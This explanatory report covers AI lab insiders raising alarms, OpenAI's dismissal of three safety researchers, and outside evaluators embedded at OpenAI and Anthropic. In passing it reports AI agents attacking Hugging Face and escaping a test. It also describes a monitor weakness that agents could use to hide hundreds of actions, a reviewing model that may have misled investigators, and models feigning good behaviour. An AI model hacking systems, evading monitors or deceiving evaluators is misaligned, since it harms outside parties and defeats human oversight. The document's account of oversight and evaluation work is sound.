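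| Staff pressing management | Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face attack | Some urged top executives to pause development |
| Congress | Members were already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI | Members of both parties called for investigations and regulation |

The clearest effect of Coxon's thread was the replies from Hubinger and Marks, who were answering him directly. He also seems to have encouraged other staff. In an internal chat seen by The New York Times, one Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Hours before the thread appeared, though, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had already posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI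 Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Amodei's essay is harder to attribute to Coxon's resignation. It came four days after the thread, and he discussed Coxon when he promoted it, so the resignation plausibly affected its timing and perhaps its urgency. But Anthropic had been asking for a way to slow down since June. When Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would slow down alongside rivals, he was also extending what he had been telling Washington in July. The summer's security failures were a major reason the companies promised to admit outside evaluators.

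On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Two days later Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). These efforts may matter more in the long run than the number of views. But there is no public evidence that any company delayed a particular model because of what Coxon or his colleagues said, and OpenAI attributed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to test results.

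### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, which gave the company's staff something more concrete to object to. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and threatened either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model, and other agencies could not have suspended one themselves. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, without setting common licensing standards for them.

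Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz published his objections quickly, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, partly so that Anthropic employees could look into the bill and ask questions. On 18 October Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised that the company would rewrite the part on state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds, and propose rules to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient evaluator.

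No public evidence shows that staff objections played any part in this. Cimino presented his statement as a response to the criticism that followed the leak, and the known critics were outsiders, including the California state senator Scott Wiener. Their criticism is enough to explain a promise made within two days. (David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had the opposite objection, that the draft threatened startups.) Employees may well have complained in private, and Anthropic may have listened, but crediting them would be a guess.

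### The case for staying

People who worry about AI but work at an AI company usually defend working there by citing what they can see from inside, what they can change, and who would replace them if they left.

Access is the easiest of these to defend. Because he still worked on the problem, Hubinger could say with authority that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. If he had resigned in 2025, readers would have wondered whether the company had found one since. But access is useful to the public only if the people who have it speak publicly. Coxon's colleagues had apparently been saying the same things to each other for some time, and those who stayed had more to tell, but several spoke publicly only after his departure gave them the opportunity.

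Influence is harder to observe. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. That is a real condition, but he is the one who judges whether it is met. Companies make the same argument about themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic's longstanding argument that a leading developer gains access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to press for adequate rules. The draft bill was a chance to do so, but Hashim thought it read like business interests winning out over safety.

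Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defended the bill as pretty reasonable and better than FRONTIER in some ways, such as auditors' access to information. He also thought it might make sense to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had grounds to worry about this, because export controls had forced it to suspend two of its models for several weeks that summer. But that experience also gave it a commercial reason to want the government's powers kept narrow. If the people who stay at Anthropic were influencing it as they hope to, their influence should have shown up in this draft, but it is difficult to find.

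The argument about replacements gives people a reason to stay only if they would do the job differently from whoever came next. A safety researcher who leaves, for example, may be replaced by someone less worried. The argument gave Coxon, a pretraining researcher, no reason to stay. If Anthropic could easily hire another, his departure barely slowed the race, but staying would not have made it any safer either.

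### Whether the case for staying is itself capture

Coxon's thread suggests a harsher view, in which a researcher who believes that AI is dangerous and that others will build it anyway concludes that careful people should build it first. Each new danger then strengthens the case for staying, because it makes careful people seem more necessary. The researcher's friends, salary and status also all come from the company. The company gets the researcher's labour, and having a worried person on staff reassures outsiders.

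This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described, except that the bank regulators came to share the banks' confidence, while Anthropic's staff say publicly that the technology is dangerous. They may instead have absorbed from the company the idea that a race is unavoidable and that their side should win it. Coxon told Axios that he had noticed what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

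The view has a serious weakness, though. If staying silent is capture, and staying and speaking is harmless dissent that the company can afford, then nothing a person does short of resigning could count against it. It would condemn a safety researcher who had quietly stopped a dangerous release. It would also empty the safety teams if everyone believed it. And people who leave can be wrong for their own reasons, including exhaustion. (Coxon described his decision as a gradual emotional thing that eventually snapped.)

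A better question is what would make a particular person leave. Colleagues can check a position such as "I will stay while my team gets the computing power it was promised, and go if a release overrides our recommendation", whereas "I will stay because things would be worse without me" is consistent with any event. Mishkin asked those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying", which is closer to the first position. Leverage requires a demand, and September's public statements contained very few demands that an employer could visibly refuse.

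### When the chief executive agrees

Amodei agreed with Coxon, so either the warning had reached him or he had not needed it. Insiders at many organisations struggle to make the person in charge hear about a danger, but Amodei had been writing about this one for years. As paddo put it, the disagreement was never about the facts. More evidence of the same danger would therefore have changed little at Anthropic, and safety staff whose only power was to supply such evidence had little influence over what the company did.

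A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still continue developing it. Stopping alone could make matters worse if a less careful rival then took the lead, and Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge of the technology. But every leading company can make this argument about the others, and they can't all be the most responsible. Each also has a large financial interest in believing it, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year.

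Irving thinks the companies exaggerate the extent to which their problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own. No company has tried this, so it is hard to know what a rival would do. Stopping together also faces real obstacles. The companies feared that an agreement to slow down could break competition law, according to The New York Times' sources. Such an agreement would also not bind Chinese developers.

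Amodei's plan had three parts: outside evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Anthropic could begin the first without anyone else's consent. The other two depend on rivals and governments, and until they agree, Anthropic can support a slowdown while continuing to compete under current conditions.

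## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The three say they acted within their jobs, which for Korbak and Balesni included talking to outside safety organisations, and that nobody has told them in writing what they did wrong. (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day The Wall Street Journal broke the news. Most accounts give only the week.)

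All three had voiced their concerns publicly, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their recent posts on X. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Wang had warned about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI tolerated these posts, much as Anthropic tolerated Evan Hubinger giving an estimate similar to Balesni's. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's complaint was about private conversations and an executive's inbox.

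### Work that meant talking to outsiders

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, lets researchers read some of a model's plans, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It may not stay readable, because a developer could design a model to do more of its reasoning internally. That might make the model more capable, but it would also make its misbehaviour harder to catch.

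In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this readability, or "monitorability". Wang was a co-author, along with senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All three then joined OpenAI, where Wang had interned in 2019. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their jobs there. Most of the remaining details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

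Korbak studied monitorability and worked to find out why it had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. After the Hugging Face attack, he became the company's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to investigate. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had already complained internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

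Balesni, a founding member of the safety group Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and worked on a proposed agreement between AI companies. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel of about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

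Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. She co-led its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made famous. No public account details any outside contact of hers that OpenAI objected to.

### Why a shared standard needs these conversations

Companies are more likely to give up a useful but unreadable design if their rivals do the same, so someone has to write an agreement they can all sign. It has to define an unreadable design precisely enough that engineers at several companies would classify the same model the same way. To find out whether a definition works at Anthropic or Google, OpenAI's staff have to ask people there, or someone neutral whom all the companies trust, such as a researcher at a nonprofit.

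These conversations carry some risk for the employer even when everyone is careful. If OpenAI's representative asks for an exemption for one technique, the others will guess that OpenAI uses it or plans to, even though nobody has shown them a confidential document. Balesni could therefore have removed every secret from his proposal, as he says he did, and still have given a reader a fairly good idea of what worried him.

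OpenAI has good reasons to keep some facts secret. A competitor could copy a model's internal design, and a hacker or foreign spy could use a plan of the company's computer systems. The danger of spying is real. The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging meetings at OpenAI. Staff and executives are also entitled to private correspondence. OpenAI has a much weaker case for keeping secret the fact that a model has become harder to monitor or that the company's agents escaped from a test.

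The same fact can belong in both groups. "This model writes down less of its reasoning than the last one" is a safety finding the public has good reason to want, but it also gives a competitor a hint about the design. A researcher who works on monitorability runs into such facts all the time.

### The leak and the inquiry

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". In a recurrent design, a model feeds its internal results back into itself, so it can keep thinking without writing anything down. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he also expressed concern about a race between companies to build models that nobody can monitor.

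Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted after a chosen time. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

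OpenAI seems to have suspected that the researchers gave Greenblatt secrets and that he passed them to a reporter. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. The three researchers also deny being its source and say they don't know who was. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That gives them a motive to keep quiet, but not a conclusive one, because a person alarmed by a new design might also want the public to hear about it.

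Korbak defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. That is reasonable for people who were discussing a hack. But once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

The phone searches may matter to more people than these three. An employee who unlocks a personal phone may expose messages sent to a lawyer, an official or a worried colleague, as well as the chats that investigators ask about. The employee can refuse in principle, but refusing during a leak inquiry makes them look guilty.

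### Two accounts for each person

The three sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and published it on 8 October. OpenAI replied on X the next day, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the statement in full. OpenAI said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private and didn't think a public exchange would resolve anything.

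| Researcher | The researcher's account | What OpenAI has said | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, and that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they stood. | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. | Which messages broke which rule |
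| Balesni | OpenAI told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had authorisation, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details. | He violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company has named no particular act. | What he allegedly shared, and whether OpenAI accepts that it authorised the contact |
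| Wang | OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. | The company had no problem with the access itself. | What it did have a problem with |

Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers dispute that Korbak was in charge of technical contact with METR or that he messaged Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI accepts that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself an offence. Both sides say they want outside assessors inside the company and models that people can monitor. They disagree about whether the three shared anything confidential, whether the rules were clear, and whether the stated reasons for the dismissals are the real ones. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI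 as a corporation" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI has broadened its accusation over time without making it more specific. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). "Beyond" suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint, which is roughly what Korbak says OpenAI told him.

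Even the subject of the alleged leak is unclear. The Journal describes a suspected leak about the design of OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If Bloomberg is right, OpenAI may have been worried about security as well as competition.

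### Retaliation, a real breach or a bad investigation

The dismissals look bad for OpenAI. It dismissed three prominent safety advocates at once, two of whom had worked on the investigation of its worst public failure, and gave them no written reasons. In the same week, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company about its cybersecurity incidents, though no public evidence connects the subpoena with the dismissals.

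But a leak inquiry could produce this pattern without anyone wanting to punish safety work. The investigators suspected Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and looked for employees who talked to him. Such a search will mostly find safety staff, because few other people at OpenAI have reason to talk to him. The company had also given these critics a good deal of responsibility. It chose Korbak as METR's contact, which it could have avoided if it wanted to silence him. Pachocki still had his job, although he had publicly voiced much the same worry about unreadable designs.

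OpenAI may have a strong case for the dismissals that it can't publish. Mowshowitz accepts that an employer can have legal, ethical and practical reasons to stay silent about a dismissal. He also suggests that OpenAI may have learned from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company told him exactly which action he was dismissed for, and whose explanation made OpenAI look worse. That lesson would encourage the company to be vague whether or not its reasons were good. Privacy only partly excuses the silence, because an employer can give an employee the reasons in writing without publishing them. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has not said whether it told the three researchers about the further breach of trust.

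Balesni has said that part of him hopes for a more mundane explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That explanation fits the public evidence at least as well as deliberate retaliation does. Investigators who found deleted messages and an open executive inbox while looking for a leaker might well have taken them as signs of a conspiracy.

As in Aschenbrenner's case, only OpenAI knows how it treated colleagues who did the same thing. If others had also used Signal to talk to outsiders about work and kept their jobs, the charge of using an unapproved channel would do little to justify the dismissals. The company has not said how many people its investigators questioned or what happened to them.

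### What staff could know beforehand

OpenAI says its policies are clear. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its internal policies for it as it went along. Both could be true. "Do not share confidential information" is a clear rule, but an employee can't tell from it whether explaining a log file to an auditor is a breach when the company has invited that auditor to read the logs.

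When there is no written answer, staff go by what their colleagues do and what their managers accept. This usually works well and is faster than asking a lawyer about every message. It stops working when someone from outside the team, such as a security investigator, compares the team's habits with the general policy. The employee may then learn that a practice wasn't permitted just because nobody had objected to it. OpenAI's comment that Signal "wasn't approved" is similarly unclear about whether using it was prohibited. If staff had a list of approved channels and a ban on all others, Korbak broke a rule. If they had only the list, he may have reasonably assumed that a common app was fine for arranging a call, and perhaps for more.

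Oral permission has a similar weakness. Balesni says he checked with his managers and understood that senior people supported his work, but an executive can support a project without approving every document shared outside the company. A dismissed employee also normally loses access to the Slack messages that might show who approved what. Google's rarely enforced two-week deadline gave its managers a similar advantage over Timnit Gebru.

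None of this clarifies Wang's case much. She says OpenAI cited the inbox as the reason for her dismissal. The company says it had no problem with her access to the inbox, but it has not offered another reason. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which it says OpenAI never raised with the letter's authors.

### Signs of fear among the remaining staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening. Pamela Mishkin, who had founded the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff a few weeks earlier, said the dismissals would have a chilling effect on any dissent.

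All of this comes from people who had already left. No current employee has publicly confirmed it under their own name, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of how often they contacted outside groups before and after October. Mowshowitz noticed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case, though some of them normally post a lot. Their silence would be explained by fear, legal advice, or a belief among those who know more that the company was right.

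The claim is still plausible, because the dismissals could frighten people even if they weren't retaliation. Suppose an employee thinks a frank call with an auditor has only a 2% chance of getting her fired. If a formal email carries almost no risk, she will probably send the email and leave out her doubts. She may do this even if she believes OpenAI's denial, since she still doesn't know what the three did and can't be sure of avoiding it. If OpenAI explained specifically why it dismissed them, she would have only one kind of conduct to fear.

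OpenAI replied that its researchers argue about safety every day, that many already work productively with outside groups, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. In an internal memo on 7 October, a research leader had said that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz welcomed these statements but gave them little weight as evidence, because OpenAI would have made them whether or not it meant them.

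The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That looks less likely now, because later in October the company announced that it had run a pilot with embedded METR and Redwood researchers. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI can still keep its partners while its own staff tell them less, which matters because even embedded auditors depend on employees to tell them which logs are worth opening.

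### Congress asks for details

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, and promised to demand an explanation. It is doubtful that "whistleblowers" is the right word, because the three deny disclosing anything confidential. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

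On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman with 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted OpenAI to continue its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

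The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report of an earlier warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to a previous letter from Casar did not mention this exchange. If the account is right, those employees raised the problem internally, as companies normally ask worried staff to do, and it changed too little. That makes outside contact more valuable, and an unexplained dismissal connected with it more harmful.

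Unlike a subpoena, a letter from 20 members of the minority party cannot force a company to answer. The press accounts from late October mention no lawsuit by the three researchers, no new contact rules at OpenAI and no resignations in protest.

### Rules that could have settled it

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did some of this in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with METR by default, except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak.

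But the same list would have put part of Korbak's and Balesni's subject off limits, because the main threat to monitorability comes from new architectures. A better rule would separate a design from its effects. For example, staff could tell an approved outsider that a new model writes down 40% less of its reasoning than the previous one, but not how the engineers did it. A small second group, bound by stricter terms, could see the design itself.

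Most of what the two sides dispute would have been easier to settle with a few pages of ordinary rules:

- A register records which outside people an employee may talk to, on what subjects, and who approved it. Balesni would either have had an entry for Greenblatt or not.
- Staff may use listed channels and no others, and the list says whether they can turn on disappearing messages. For an outside inquiry, the company keeps a copy that neither side can delete, which would have answered most questions about Korbak.
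- Access to someone else's inbox expires after a month unless that person renews it. An employee who opens the wrong email and reports it the same day has not committed an offence.
- Investigators may look only at work messages on a personal phone, with someone independent present.
- Before dismissing anyone who works on safety, the company states in writing which rule the person broke and how, and lets them answer. The Safety and Security Committee gets both documents.

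The last of these matters most, because it would work even for unforeseen problems that the others don't cover. OpenAI's safety staff still have no protection from removal, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs. The committee could be useful even without a veto over dismissals. If its members saw both the accusation and the reply, they could tell whether the company was losing people who had broken its trust or people who had told it something unwelcome.

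OpenAI would have gained from such rules too. It could have named the rule that each researcher broke without revealing any secret, and its remaining staff would have known what to avoid. The rules would not identify whoever talked to The Information, and if one of the three did pass on a secret design, their existing confidentiality agreements surely covered it. Clear rules can also be bad ones. If OpenAI required every message to METR to go through its lawyers, staff would know what was allowed, but Korbak could hardly have helped METR read the logs that way.

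## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are employed by an outside body but work inside an AI company, with access close to that of its staff. METR's investigators, for example, were working in OpenAI's offices, which allowed Tomek Korbak to help them read OpenAI's logs. An AI company can't fire embedded evaluators or cut their pay over an unwelcome finding, but it decides what they see, how much of it they may publish and whether they can come back.

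METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has worked this way at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It began as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. It had far less access in its early work. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team described informal trials for which companies had provided some non-public access and free computing, without formally committing to continue.

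### Terms at the two companies

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

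In a separate OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood tested how well the company monitors its own agents. The pilot began eight days before the incident inquiry, but METR and Redwood did not publish their summary until 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe a broader agreement with METR that Anthropic had announced a week earlier.

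| | Incident inquiry at OpenAI | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | METR's agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two from METR and one from Redwood, on contract to METR | One from METR and one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Days | Six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August | Three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August | Announced on 15 October; press reports give no end date |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | Press reports give no terms; METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Press reports give no terms; the same METR policy applies |
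| Data seen, and when | About 285 transcripts on the first two visits, about 1,300 by the end of the third | Internal code, documents and some technical staff throughout, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, for as long as the agreement runs |
| Topics excluded | Whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training caused it, OpenAI's safeguards, and its own investigation and repairs | Anything beyond the monitoring system as it stood by 21 July | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
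| Redaction right | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms; METR could state whether anything important was missing | Sensitive information; the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute a redaction |
| Right to publish | Yes, after redaction | A broad summary only | Yes; Anthropic has no veto |

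The incident inquiry was planned to last two days. Wijk and colleagues noted gaps in their data after each of the first two visits, and OpenAI invited them back both times. If they had stopped as planned, they would have based their report on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw, all selected by OpenAI through searches for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data when it could have refused. It also chose the dates the inquiry covered and added one of the inquiry's seven questions, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

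Even with the full set of transcripts, the three investigators could not read them all. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish. The investigators already relied on OpenAI for the evidence, and they gave most of the reading to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

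METR had wanted more access than it got. On 28 July it published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thought investigators would need: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or test environments, and interviews with staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI had cut off access to the model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

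The monitoring pilot was smaller and produced results quickly. Its two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. Because the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, readers cannot estimate how much is missing from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

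### The dispute over who controls publication

Both companies had promised evaluators independence in September. Amodei, responding to the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. At the end of the month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation among four safety measures. The company signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how the evaluations should work.

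In private negotiations, however, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared trade secrets would leak to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies and evaluators were also discussing whether lab employees should watch the embedded teams at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

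Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from new evaluators, while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of anyone's report, and that its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. OpenAI's statement fairly describes the incident inquiry but not the monitoring pilot.

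A right to redact can have much the same effect as a veto if it is broad enough. Suppose an evaluator writes that a company's monitors missed 30% of dangerous actions in a test, and the company removes the figure as confidential. The published sentence still reports a weakness, but readers can't tell how serious it is. In the incident inquiry, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let METR publish thirty, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. Wijk and colleagues also corrected the report and adjusted its emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, though they say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

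The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement while they were drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone for this to happen. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and a thoroughly captured team would be unlikely to have published the footnote. But readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without this concern.

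METR had felt similar pressure before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents could start operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements, but they could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had left after a bad private report, readers would not have known it had taken part. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. This is an ordinary editorial standard if it also applies to flattering claims.

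### Anthropic's tiers and METR's requests

Anthropic's October agreement answers some of these complaints. It sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those at the lowest investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started there, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. At the top, the publication rights are similar but the access resembles an employee's, and METR was the only organisation there in October. (Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, was also due to become an embedded evaluator, but its terms were still under discussion.)

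METR's right to challenge redactions gives Anthropic a reason to make few of them. If METR says a redaction was unjustified, outsiders don't learn what the passage contained, but they know to ask about it. The exclusion of model architecture limits this check considerably, since METR could presumably report that a model had become harder to monitor without being able to see why.

Anthropic also set out what it thinks a good evaluator needs. According to Infobae, the requirements are enough expertise to notice when a test has failed (for example, because the model was only pretending to be well behaved), financial and operational independence, access that extends to how the company trained the model, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement did not meet all of these requirements. Starting a new partner on a small job makes some sense, but Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves to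 a higher tier, which gives an evaluator hoping to move up a reason to be agreeable.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to publish assessments promptly, disclose limits on access and redactions, and let evaluators interview staff in private. Private interviews can reveal things that documents leave out. An engineer may know that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline, but she is less likely to mention it with a manager in the room. In September, more than 200 researchers had also signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. CNA reports that Anthropic gives METR office space and internal access, but does not say whether Anthropic agreed to private interviews.

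OpenAI chose a more cautious arrangement. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked them to the White House accord in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They may interview only employees OpenAI authorises, though they can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might make the company look bad.

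According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. So if the engineer reports the skipped test, Apollo must find a record of the omission or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections. But asking for confirmation may show the company what somebody said and, in a small team, probably who said it.

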